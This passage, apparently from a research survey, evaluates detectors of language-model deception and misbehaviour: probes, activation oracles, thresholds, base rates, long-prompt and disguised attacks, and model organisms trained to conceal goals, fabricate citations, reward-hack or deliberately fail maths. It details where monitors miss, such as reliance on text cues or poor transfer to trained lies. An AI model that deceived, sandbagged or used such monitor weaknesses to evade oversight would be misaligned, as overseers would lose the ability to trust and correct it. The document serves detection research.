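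The correction changed only the threshold. The probe and its scores stayed the same, so its AUROC did too. The corrected threshold caught fewer lies, so the original must have been lower, and it presumably flagged more than 1% of the harmless replies. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that the choice of threshold was unstable and that a small change, such as using a different layer, could greatly change the share of lies caught.

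### Misses at a fixed false-positive rate

AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use. Suppose 2% of harmless cases score higher than every lie, and every lie scores higher than the remaining 98%. The AUROC is 0.98, but a threshold that flags 1% of harmless cases catches no lies. McKenzie and colleagues' probe has a milder form of this problem, as it caught 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false-positive rate.

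The gap can also come from a threshold that does not suit the test cases. Cooney and colleagues prompted a Qwen model to assume that the user was a man (or, in another version, a woman) and to deny it when asked. Their version of the Goldowsky-Dill probe tended to score the lies above the honest answers (AUROC 0.68). But at the threshold they had set on Alpaca, its balanced accuracy was 0.5, which is no better than chance. Reporting only the AUROC would have suggested that the probe worked to some degree at that threshold.

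A miss rate reported without its false-positive rate can be just as misleading. One of Kramár and colleagues' designs missed none of the attacks hidden in very long prompts, but it also flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) points out that an automated auditor looking for faults in code can reach any recall by flagging more. It therefore reports its own auditor's 30% recall only together with the 16% false-positive rate.

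### When misbehaviour is rare

Even a detector with known error rates gives weak reassurance when bad cases are rare. Take the corrected figure for the Goldowsky-Dill probe, rounded to 73%, with 1% false positives, and suppose that 100 of one million interactions are bad:

| | Alarm | Quiet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 73 | 27 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,072 | 989,928 | 1,000,000 |

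Only one alarm in 138 is real. The quiet cases contain 27 bad interactions out of 989,928, so a quiet readout lowers the risk from 100 per million to about 27 per million. In general,

risk after a quiet readout = risk before × miss rate / (share of all cases that stay quiet).

When misbehaviour is rare and false positives are few, the probe leaves almost all cases unflagged, and the risk that an unflagged case is bad falls roughly in proportion to the miss rate. The correction to the threshold therefore matters most for someone who relies on unflagged cases being safe. If the probe caught 96% of bad cases, only 4 per million unflagged cases would be bad, about a seventh of the corrected figure. The share of alarms that are real would change much less, to one in 105 from one in 138.

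The probe makes 10,026 errors in the million interactions, against 100 for a rule that never raises an alarm. The probe is still worth running if someone can review its 10,072 alarms, because a rule that never raises an alarm catches none of the bad cases. The calculation also assumes that bad interactions in use resemble the role-playing scenarios on which Cooney and colleagues measured the 73% detection rate. The miss rate may be very different for other kinds of bad interactions.

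### Longer prompts

Kramár and colleagues tested probes on long prompts, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens and were mostly code. In the attacks, they placed a harmful request at the beginning, at the end or just before the last block of code. They set all thresholds on short prompts, giving each type of false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of each type of missed attack. The table shows the share of attacks that five of the probes missed and the share of ordinary long prompts they flagged.

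| Probe | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Linear, exponential moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 14.2% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
| Rolling window (their chosen design) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |

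In the plain average, a 200-token request contributes about 0.02% of the score. With a miss rate of 99.1% and a false positive rate of 0.5%, a negative readout would lower a risk of 100 per million only to 99.6 per million. The attention probe also failed mainly by missing attacks. Kramár and colleagues attribute its false alarms on long prompts to its weighting, but it raised none of these at this threshold.

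Two different changes eliminated most of the misses. Training the attention probe on long prompts cut its miss rate from 87.9% to 1.3%, but made training 22 times as expensive. The rolling-window probe, trained only on short prompts, had a miss rate of 3.0% because the surrounding text does not dilute its score. The activations therefore still carried enough information to find most of the requests, and at least part of the original failure came from how the probes combined their token scores.

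Neither change helped much with the disguised attacks. The chosen probe missed 42.5% of them, about the same as the attention probe it improved on. Its overall weighted test error was 2.64%, which does not reflect this high miss rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read the text, did better on these attacks but still missed 20.7% and 33.9% respectively. Some of the difficulty therefore comes from the attacks themselves and is not specific to probes.

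All of these figures measure how well a probe recognises a harmful prompt. Finding out how often the model complies with such prompts would require a separate measurement.

### Changes of style

Kumar tested a subtler shift by applying the probes trained on instructed lies to models told to answer in one of eight styles, such as that of a pirate, a poet or a robot. For each style he collected 200 honest and 200 deceptive replies. The average AUROC over the eight styles fell to 0.65 for the 1B model, 0.76 for the 4B, 0.61 for the 12B and 0.485, about chance, for the 27B. Kumar's explanation is that larger models follow style instructions more faithfully and so overwrite the surface cues the probes relied on.

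Kumar then trained new probes for the 4B and 27B models on the original data plus replies in four of the styles, and tested them on the other four. The average AUROC on these unseen styles was 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B. He concludes that the collapse was entirely an artefact of narrow training data.

The results for the 27B model don't fully support this conclusion, because the second experiment also changed the layer from 27 to 34. On the four styles that the new probe had not seen, the AUROCs were:

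| Training data | Layer | Average AUROC, 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 27 | 0.485 |
| Original only | 34 | 0.921 |
| Original plus four styles | 34 | 0.983 |

A probe at layer 34 that never trained on varied styles already achieves most of the recovery. Kumar notes the change of layer and rightly says that the last two rows are comparable with each other. Their difference, 0.062, is the gain from the additional training data. Varied data may have contributed more than that, since the new layer was chosen during the style experiment. Both layers gave almost perfect results on plain text, so someone with only the original data would have had little reason to prefer the new one.

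The recovered probes still have the labelling problem described above, since they may have learned to recognise an instruction to lie in any style. Training on more styles also doesn't show that a probe can detect other kinds of deception, such as the cases where Kumar's AUROC fell to 0.147. Retraining Kumar's probes on the old data, at the layer that worked best for the new kind of deception, did not improve them overall. All of these results are AUROCs, so they don't show how many lies the probes would miss at a 1% false-positive rate.

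### Generalisation as a choice of subspace

A probe can detect one kind of deception almost perfectly and fail on another. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, propose that the activations contain directions that work for both kinds, but that the probe fails because its training data doesn't favour them over others. They trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B using the role-playing scenarios from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, then tested the probes on three other datasets from the same work: reports in which the model may conceal insider trading, the model's answers when asked to confirm what it did, and cases of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

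Their method relies on principal components, which are the directions along which a set of activations varies most, in descending order. They computed the first 100 components of the role-playing activations and compared several ways of training a probe:

| Probe | Insider-trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing data, all directions | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Role-playing data, 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
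| Role-playing data, components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |

For the last row, they added one component at a time, always the one that most improved the AUROC on labelled examples of the new kind. The search stopped after about 15 components. The probe's weights still came only from role-playing data, so a small set of directions was enough to carry the distinction over. Yoo and Skapars treat this row as an upper bound, because the selection used labels that a real user would not have. (The third dataset says little, since the ordinary probe already scored 0.874 on it.)

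To choose components without such labels, they showed a language model the examples with the highest and lowest values on each component. The model described what seemed to distinguish the two groups and rated how well that difference would generalise. Probes restricted to the 19 top-rated components closed 78% of the gap to the upper bound on the insider-trading reports, but only 25% on sandbagging. Probes restricted to the components that the original probe weighted most heavily did no better than probes using all directions, which suggests that the features that helped most on role-playing were largely specific to it.

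This account fits the two-number example from the beginning. If every lie in the training data were also informal, the probe could use honesty, formality or a mixture of both and get the same training result. Only data that included formal lies or informal honest statements would show which direction generalizes to new data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tries to supply such data with a small training set on city locations, translations and chemical symbols, designed to remove confounders that its tests had found in earlier probes.

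The evidence for the subspace account comes from one model, one layer and one training dataset. Yoo and Skapars did not ablate the selected directions, so their descriptions of what the components encode remain interpretations. But a probe trained directly on labelled examples of the new kinds, within the same 100 components, reached AUROCs between 0.87 and 0.95. The original probe's poor transfer is therefore not evidence that the activations lack the information, or that e*, the lowest error any rule could reach, is high.

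### Reward-hacking probes

Deception is hard to evaluate partly because labelling it requires knowing what the model believes. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) applies probes to reward hacking, where researchers can compare a probe's alarms with what the agent did. Goodfire, an interpretability company, ran three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50–96% of the runs. It found a direction associated with hacking by taking a difference of means over simple synthetic code examples. The web texts that most strongly activated this direction included passages about computer makers designing for speed tests and an image-translation system that hid information to cheat at its task.

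Goodfire reports that its probes catch hacks that monitors reading the model's written reasoning miss, and that they generalise well beyond their training data. *Breaking Bad* (2026) describes the work as using honeypots, which are tempting shortcuts planted in a task to reveal whether the agent takes them. A honeypot gives a much firmer label than an estimate of belief, because the agent either used the shortcut or did not. Some of Goodfire's other signs of hacking, such as reasoning about hidden tests and copying a solution from memory, are less firm because someone must again interpret the model's text to decide whether they occurred.

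Finding hacks that another monitor missed shows that the probe adds something, but it doesn't give the probe's miss rate, because both monitors may have missed other hacks. The miss rate is especially important at the frequencies Goodfire observed. For illustration, a probe with the same error rates as the corrected Goldowsky-Dill probe would catch 73% of hacks at a 1% false positive rate. If half of all runs contained hacking, about 99% of its alarms would be real, but 21% of unflagged runs would still contain hacks. If 96% of runs contained hacking, 87% of unflagged runs would. The same detector leaves only 27 bad cases per million when misbehaviour is rare, but at these higher frequencies an unflagged run would give almost no reassurance.

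### Narrow training data or a limit of probes

These studies differ on whether better training data would prevent such failures. The strongest evidence that narrow training data caused them comes from Gemini's long prompts, where the same attention design went from missing most attacks to missing almost none after it trained on long examples. Yoo and Skapars' result also supports this explanation, since linear probes did well on the new kinds of deception once they had labels for them. Linear rules are evidently powerful enough for many of these tasks.

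However, more varied training data does not reliably help. Cooney and colleagues trained the Goldowsky-Dill probe on its original dataset and on a more varied one for 31 open models, then tested both versions on prompted lies with a wide range of motives. The median balanced accuracy was 0.84 with the original data and 0.81 with the varied data. The varied data raised balanced accuracy from 0.84 to 0.92 for one Qwen model but lowered it from 0.95 to 0.82 for a closely related one. If varied data does not separate the intended feature from the shortcuts, it may give the probe other shortcuts to learn.

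Some of the remaining error may come from probes reading only a single layer. Cooney and colleagues searched over training datasets, amounts of data, probe designs and other settings on GLM 5.1, and their best single-layer probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.91. They suggest that probes reading several layers might do better. Mislabelled cases could also explain part of the error.

Kumar also argues that deception has no single direction, partly because a probe restricted to the first principal component reached an AUROC of only 0.61–0.80. This test is weaker than it looks because an ordinary linear probe also scores along a single direction, and his reached at least 0.998 on the same data. The first component is the direction of greatest variation, which may have little to do with lying. The probes' failure to transfer between datasets is better evidence, but it rules out only the directions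 those probes found. Yoo and Skapars' search suggests that other directions may transfer much better.

A developer can correct for narrow data only after finding the kind of case it lacks. Kramár and colleagues knew that users send long prompts and could create examples of them. Nobody has a comparable supply of labelled cases in which a model conceals a goal it acquired in training. The probes that Cooney and colleagues tested did much worse on models trained to hide a belief than on models prompted to lie.

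## Check that the readout carries more than the text does

A probe can predict a behaviour accurately because the text reveals it. If a prompt includes the instruction "answer these questions badly on purpose", or the model's written reasoning includes "I should hide this from the user", the activations encode those words. A probe for underperformance or deception can then score well by detecting the words, and it will miss a model that misbehaves without them. Kumar's probes seem to have relied on the text in this way, since they scored failed lies as highly as successful ones when the prompt had instructed the model to lie in both cases.

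For one fixed model, the data-processing inequality limits a readout to information in the full text. A readout can contain more when the domain includes several models. For example, two models can give the same denial to the same question when one is lying and the other is telling the truth. No text classifier can tell these cases apart, so a probe that does must use information that isn't in the text.

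### Compare the probe with a text classifier

The simplest check is to run a text classifier on the same cases, and even a crude one can be informative. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) asked models multiple-choice questions with a hint that the answer key favoured a certain option. They tested whether probes could detect when a model argued for an option it did not believe. Their main results leave out the model's reasoning, but when they included it for four models, every AUROC rose. However, the reasoning mentioned the hint in 98–100% of the deceptive cases and only 60–74% of the honest ones. A rule that flagged every case where the reasoning mentioned the hint would therefore have an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.70 without using any activations. They acknowledge that part of the rise may come from the hint in the text.

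A keyword rule is the weakest baseline a probe should be compared with. In work on models that lie under pressure, Anthropic fine-tuned lie detectors on half of the types of lie. The detectors reached an AUROC of about 0.95 on those types and 0.70–0.75 on the other half. Larger models that were prompted without this fine-tuning often did better. A probe that outperforms a small text classifier may therefore still do worse than a large model reading the same transcript.

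The text classifier also needs all the text that came before the activation. If a probe uses only activations from the model's answer and the classifier gets only the answer's text, the comparison favours the probe, because the attention layers have already carried information from the prompt and the reasoning into those activations.

### Remove the words that give the behaviour away

If a probe relies on certain words, deleting them should make it perform worse. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (ICML 2026) tests this for sandbagging, bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The textual evidence included the model's reasoning and the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation). Filtering out this evidence lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38, depending on the setting.

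A high AUROC on unfiltered text can hide a complete failure on the cases that matter. Suppose that 78% of sandbagging cases contain words that lift their scores above every honest case, and that the probe is at chance on the other 22%. The AUROC is then

0.78 × 1 + 0.22 × 0.5 = 0.89.

This happens to be the AUROC that the ICML study reports for sandbagging before filtering.

To test a probe without certain words, researchers have to remove them from the input and recompute the activations. Leaving the words' positions out of the average isn't enough, because later activations already contain information from them. But if the deleted words include an instruction to sandbag that caused the wrong answer, the model now processes that answer without the instruction that led to it. A drop in AUROC could then mean either that the probe relied on the words or that deleting them also removed the intention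 to sandbag.

Model organisms avoid this problem because the cause of the behaviour is in their weights. The organisms trained for the ICML study misbehave without mentioning it anywhere in their output. On these organisms, the probes' AUROC was 0.58 for bias and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.74 and 0.89 on unfiltered text. This supports the view that the probes had relied on the text. Alternatively, the organisms may have learned to give bad answers without representing them as bad, which would leave nothing for a probe to detect.

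### Control labels and untrained networks

Hewitt and Liang introduced a check on the probe itself in 2019. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, then trained a probe to predict these labels. No language model computes such labels, so a probe that predicts them has memorised which word has which label. They preferred probes that did much better on the real labels than on the random ones. One could also give each prompt template or topic in a deception dataset a random label. A probe that predicts these labels as well as it predicts lying may only be recognising templates or topics.

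This check matters more for larger probes because they can memorise far more. For the model organisms in their study, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained linear probes with about 31,000 adjustable numbers in total, and nonlinear probes with up to 7.9 million.

Another comparison uses the same probe on an untrained network. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They found places in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because they ran many statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests. With 100 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about five come out positive by chance.

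*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows a similar effect in a BERT model with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several components of the activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this with some accuracy. Correcting for the number of tests removes the spurious correlations. But in harder cases, a result is well above chance and still no better than one from a random network.

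A probe can work on a network with random weights because the network still turns different words into different activations. The probe can learn that "terrible" goes with bad reviews even though the network has no concept of a bad review. The paper recommends repeating the whole analysis on the same architecture with random weights. For probes, this comparison eliminated some false discoveries and made others much smaller. The paper also suggests less drastic alternatives, such as randomising one block of layers or using a checkpoint from partway through training, to find out where the information arises.

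If a probe works better on a trained network than on an untrained one, then training made the property easier to read. But training also makes a network much better at representing the meaning of its text, so a probe can pass this test and still rely on words in the text that give the property away. For a trait that someone has trained into a model, a closer comparison uses the same transcript in the same model before that training.

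### Activation oracles

Activation oracles are language models fine-tuned to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle receives the activations in place of part of its input, and both the question and its answer are in ordinary language. Its answers are more flexible than a probe's score but more open to the textual shortcut.

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) examines the publicly released oracles for Qwen3 models. Oracles are trained mostly to predict the tokens near an activation, so they can reconstruct the nearby text and paraphrase it. The paper calls this text inversion and finds that it explains many apparent successes. An oracle can also answer from its own knowledge, as happened when the researchers asked about topics that Chinese models censor.

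The researchers then designed three tasks in which text inversion could not help:

- The oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model had written any of it. It gave the same handful of numbers whatever the problem was.
- The oracle had to recognise reasoning that justified an answer chosen to please the user but never mentioned the user. It could not reliably distinguish this from ordinary reasoning.
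- The oracle had to say what confused the model about a logic puzzle with a key fact missing. It could not identify the problem.

The oracles did better when asked why a model had abandoned a line of reasoning, but edits to the text showed that their correct answers mostly restated nearby keywords. They did show a real signal on tasks closer to their training, such as detecting steering before it affected the model's text. The researchers recommend, as standard checks, tasks that control for text inversion and a version of each test with the activations removed. They consider the limitations fixable.

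### Verify a hidden belief

The hardest test of a readout is whether it reveals a belief that the model's answer denies. Before researchers can call the denial a lie, they must establish that the model believes the opposite. For facts the model already knows, they can ask a neutral question and then apply pressure. Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did this in June 2026 with general-knowledge questions. They kept only the questions a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then used 64 prompts telling it to be honest and 64 telling it to lie. Some of the prompts involved role-play, which may lead a model to adopt the false belief instead of lying about it.

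Beliefs that come from fine-tuning are harder to check. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may be lying, may have come to believe it, or may only have learned to produce the words. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of publicly available model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. Many of these organisms started from Llama 3.3 70B, whose self-reports are unreliable. Without any special training, it falsely confessed to each of four hidden behaviours on 7 or 8 of 40 questions, while two recent Qwen models did so on at most one.

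Cooney and colleagues therefore built 13 new organisms from two Qwen models with 27 billion weights each. One type secretly assumes that the user is a woman, another fabricates citations on AI safety, and another deliberately fails maths questions in English. They wrote instructions describing each behaviour and had the model answer about 2,000 questions with those instructions in place. After another model made small corrections to the transcripts, they removed the instructions and fine-tuned the original model on the transcripts.

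Each organism reasons about its secret before denying it. When someone asks whether it knows their gender, the organism writes in its reasoning that it knows but should deny it, then answers that it has no such information. Cooney and colleagues kept a denial as a lie only if the reasoning showed that the organism believed otherwise.

An organism could have learned to recite this reasoning, so they also tested whether the belief affected tasks unlike those in training. For example, when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, the organism that assumes the user is female chose the feminine form of the verb. The gender organisms used the assumed gender in 60% of such tasks for the older Qwen model and 78% for the newer one. On 94% of new maths questions, the organisms that fail maths reasoned about underperforming.

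Cooney and colleagues point out that this verification is circular. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already lie detection, so the test can include only lies that some method has already detected. It excludes lies that leave no trace in the reasoning or elsewhere. Their check also favours any detector that reads the reasoning. They group the other possible evidence into behaviour in other contexts, internal activations and how the model acquired the belief, and do not claim that any of it is enough on its own.

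### Results on the AISI organisms

Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors. The first was a large language model that read each transcript, including the reasoning, and judged whether the answer was a lie. The second was the Goldowsky-Dill probe with the corrected threshold. The other two rely on follow-up questions. The Did-You-Lie probe uses the activation at the model's yes-or-no reply when it is asked whether it lied in its last message. The unrelated-questions classifier compares the log probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 other yes-or-no questions asked after the answer.

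All four detected prompted lies more accurately in more capable models. Across 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion weights, the rank correlation between balanced accuracy and a general capability index ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. The table compares median values for prompted lies from the two original Qwen models with those for trained lies from the organisms.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
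|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The language-model judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the organisms, partly because it could read the reasoning that made each lie eligible for the test. The two probes have the same AUROC on trained lies, so they rank the answers about equally well. Much of the difference in their balanced accuracy must come from how well their thresholds transfer.

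To separate the effect of training from that of the behaviour, Cooney and colleagues also tested the detectors on the Qwen model they had prompted to hide the user's gender. The Goldowsky-Dill probe and the unrelated questions both performed near chance there, so they seem unsuited to this kind of secret. But the Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so its failure on the trained organisms appears to come from the fine-tuning, which may have changed how the model represents the lie or made the denial less of a lie. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

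### More data and richer probes

In October 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues at FAR.AI reported much better results on the same type of organism. They trained their probes on FIBS, a dataset of 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. In about three quarters of the transcripts, someone asks a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and the transcript ends with a true or false reply. For instance, a model may lie and then admit it, or answer honestly and then deny having done so. The transcript or common knowledge shows which replies are false. Another model wrote most of the text, so the same transcripts can be used to train probes for many models.

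Their most powerful probe, the axial probe, is a small transformer. It takes activations from six layers at every token of the last exchange and applies attention first across tokens and then across layers. For most tests, they append a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and run the transcript once with the reply "Yes" and once with "No". They then subtract one probe score from the other, which cancels any bias that the context adds to both.

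They describe three tests as ones that monitors reading text cannot solve. The multiple-choice test with hints only partly fits this description. They counted an option as the model's belief if the model chose it in all ten neutral attempts, and a capable model this consistent is probably right in most cases. A text classifier that knows the correct answers could then flag many of the deceptive answers. Another test used models developed in China that sometimes give false answers on politically sensitive topics. All four kinds of probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. But Claude Haiku 4.5 produced the labels by reading the answers, so text was clearly enough for a model without the same censorship. The honest answers also came from only 2 to 22 questions per model, so the probes could have used topic as a shortcut.

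The test with hidden goals does require information from outside the text. It uses seven of the AISI organisms and an eighth, bird-labs, which Hollinsworth and colleagues trained to promote a fictional cloud provider. They asked each organism about its own goal, which it falsely denied having, and about the other organisms' goals, which it truthfully denied having. They then removed the reasoning and appended the follow-up question. The table compares the axial probe with an activation oracle and self-report, which measures how much more probability the model gives to "No" than to "Yes" when asked whether it was truthful.

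| Organism | Probe AUROC | Oracle AUROC | Self-report AUROC | Lies the probe caught at 2% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal welfare | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 50% |
| Flattery of Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 42% |
| False citations | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 37% |
| Self-promotion | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 17% |
| Deliberate failure at maths | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 5% |
| Assumes user is female | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 48% |
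| Assumes user is male | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 25% |
| Bird-labs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% |

The probes cannot have obtained these results from the questions alone, because the goals that one organism truthfully denies are the goals that others have. Suppose a detector ranked the denials only by the goal in question. The goal it ranked highest would give an AUROC of 1 for the organism with that goal, the lowest would give 0, and the average would be about 0.5. The axial probe averages 0.87. (Each organism has its own probe, but all of them learned from the same transcripts.)

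The same argument applies to the newer, pre-release oracle from the research lab Transluce. Its good results suggest that not all oracles fail as the earlier ones did. But it is a much larger detector, and it reads every layer and every input position.

However, the probe adds little to self-report on average. The median AUROC is 0.91 for both, and self-report is much better on the two gender organisms. An auditor could have done about as well here by reading the probabilities of a direct answer.

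### The 99.5% result

In this study's best-known result, Hollinsworth and colleagues used the axial probe to separate bird-labs's false denials of the goal from another organism's truthful denials of the same goal. The probe achieved an AUROC of 99.5% on transcripts with the reasoning removed, which had the same structure. A text classifier could not separate them, but the activations came from two different models, which might get different probe scores for reasons unrelated to lying.

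Bird-labs also allows a comparison within one model, because its hidden goal is active only when the system prompt marks the user as an enterprise customer. On new questions about graphics processors, it recommended Bird Labs in 158 of 159 cases for enterprise users and in none of 159 for free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared its denials of this goal with its truthful denials of other goals. The AUROC for telling the two apart was 0.997 for enterprise users, where the denials of this goal were lies, and 0.745 for free users, where the goal was inactive.

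A value of 0.745 is still well above chance, so something besides the lie also affects the scores, perhaps the subject of the question or a trace of the goal that persists for free users. But at a threshold that flagged 2% of the truthful denials, the probe flagged 94% of the denials to enterprise users and only 2% of those to free users. This is good evidence that the probe responds to whether the goal is active, though it comes from the easiest of the eight organisms, on which self-report and the oracle were also nearly perfect.

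### What differs between the two studies

Hollinsworth and colleagues write that the AISI study found probes ineffective in this setting and that their own are highly effective in it. They compare the axial probe with the Did-You-Lie probe, the best of the AISI probes, and list several differences:

| | Did-You-Lie probe | Axial probe |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The organism's own answers about which country a city is in | FIBS |
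| Activations | One layer, one token | Six layers, all tokens of the last exchange |
| Follow-up question | Whether the model lied | None in this comparison |
| Organisms | Built from two Qwen models | Only those built from the newer one |
| Honest cases | Answers to control questions, such as whether the model knows the user's age | Denials of other organisms' goals |

The median AUROC was 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe and 0.94 for the axial probe. Linear probes that used a single layer but were trained on FIBS scored between 0.74 and 0.86 at the four deepest of the six layers. The richer design therefore accounts for about half of the gap if we compare it with the best of those layers, and all of it if we compare it with the worst. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not separate the effects of the other differences, so it remains unclear how much their much larger dataset contributed.

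This comparison also included the organisms' reasoning. Each lie was selected for the test because its reasoning revealed the goal, and each honest denial because its reasoning did not. The axial probe covers the whole final turn, including that reasoning, so it could score well from the wording alone. The results with the reasoning removed are therefore a safer guide. For the seven AISI organisms, the median AUROC is then 0.90, still well above 0.75. For the two gender organisms, removing the reasoning lowered the AUROC from an average of 0.95 to 0.81 and 0.83, though adding the follow-up question may also have contributed to that drop.

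The gap narrows further at a fixed threshold. At 2% false positives, the axial probe caught a median of 37% of lies across the seven AISI organisms. This corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 0.68, compared with the 0.65 that Cooney and colleagues reported for the Did-You-Lie probe, although the cases and thresholds differ. If 100 in a million answers were lies, an answer that such a probe didn't flag would still have about a 64 in a million chance of being a lie.

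Hollinsworth and colleagues released FIBS and their trained probes, so other groups can repeat the tests, except those that use the oracle, which Transluce shared privately. FAR.AI has built SynthDeception, a follow-up dataset of synthetic scenarios in which agents work in several domains. FAR.AI uses the scenarios to train new probes and to test the FIBS probes on models of different sizes. These tests cover new kinds of cases, but they come from the same organisation and are not an independent replication of the results on hidden goals.

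### When a probe disagrees with the belief check

The axial probe did worst on the organism that deliberately fails maths, with an AUROC of 0.63, and the oracle also did worst on this organism. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the probe may be right and that the organism may not believe it has the goal when someone asks. They note that it writes in its reasoning that it is trained to underperform, while the gender organisms write that they know the user's gender. When they added an earlier turn in which the organism answered a maths question wrongly, the probe's AUROC rose to 0.93.

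Other evidence suggests the opposite. On nearly all new maths questions, the AISI organisms of this type reasoned about underperforming, and every lie in the test had reasoning that revealed the goal. Elsewhere in their paper, Hollinsworth and colleagues accept training as evidence of belief, so this organism's training should count too. The added turn also weakens the test because it puts the wrong answer into the visible text. Anyone who can do the maths can then see that the denial is doubtful, and the case resembles the ones the probe trained on.

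If researchers can always explain a low score by saying the belief was absent, no result can count against the probe. They can avoid this by getting separate evidence of the belief before they run the probe. Bird-labs, for example, should reveal its goal when given a password, and it did so in 99 of 100 conversations with enterprise users and in 1 of 100 with free users.

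## Test whether the model uses what the readout reads

A readout can carry more information than the text and still be a by-product that the model computes but doesn't use. Suppose a coding agent cheats when its honest attempts keep failing, and a probe reads how long the session has lasted. If the long sessions in the tests are exactly the ones with repeated failures, the probe predicts cheating without error. Users then start to bring long tasks that go well, until only half of the long sessions involve repeated failures. If half of all sessions are long, e*, the lowest error that any rule can reach from this readout, rises from 0 to 25%, even though neither the probe nor the model has changed. A readout of the state that makes the agent cheat would still predict cheating, unless some other cause of cheating had appeared.

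Evidence that the model uses what a readout reads is a reason to expect the readout to stay accurate on untested cases. Error rates alone can't provide this reason, because a readout of something that only correlates with the behaviour may have the same error rate on a test set as a readout of something that causes it.

### Detecting, steering and removing

There are three tests to run on a direction w, which we take to have length 1:

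| Test | Calculation | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | score = w·h | The score predicts the behaviour on the tested cases |
| Steer | h′ = h + αw | A push of size α along w is enough to change the behaviour |
| Remove | h′ = h − (w·h)w | The behaviour depended on the activation's component along w |

For example, if w is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (5, 0), the score is 3. Subtracting 3w, which is (1.8, 2.4), leaves (3.2, −2.4), an activation with a score of 0.

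Steering can succeed along a direction that the model hardly uses. Suppose the agent cheats whenever its activation's component along another direction, u, reaches 2, and w is almost at right angles to u, with w·u = 0.1. Adding 20w to an honest run raises the component along u by 2, so the agent cheats. In a run where the agent cheats without steering, suppose the component along u is 4 and the score on w is 3. Removing w lowers the component along u by only 0.3, to 3.7, and the agent still cheats. Steering worked because the push was far larger than any score on w that the model produces by itself.

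*Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) adds a direction to test whether it is sufficient for a behaviour and removes it to test whether it is necessary. The study found directions from which a probe could read empathy, but intervening on them only partially shifted automated empathy ratings. Some prompts already drew replies near the top of the rating scale, so adding a direction could raise their ratings only slightly, and the researchers relied mainly on removal to judge necessity. They removed the direction at every layer and token position, which stops later layers from restoring it.

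Failed steering is just as easy to misread. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear readout recovered the truth perfectly, but pushing activations along its direction by up to 8.6% of their typical length produced no ordered response. The model had answered none of these test cases truthfully before the pushes, so the test could only have detected an increase in truthful answers. The researchers also tried choosing the sign of each push from the correct answer, in case the effects of a fixed push cancelled out across trials.

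Steering that is strong enough in one case may do little in another. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards "unknown" on trivia questions that the models had answered wrongly. Steering raised the rate at which a model declined to answer by 18 to 44 percentage points when its wrong answers varied from sample to sample, but by only 2 to 5 points when it kept repeating the same wrong answer. The effect of steering may also change over the course of a conversation, so a steering result, like an error rate, needs to be reported with the domain it applies to.

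### Amnesic probing

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, credits Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) with first using a trained probe to steer a model. The removal test for probes comes from *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020), which removed grammatical information from BERT to test whether the model uses it to predict words.

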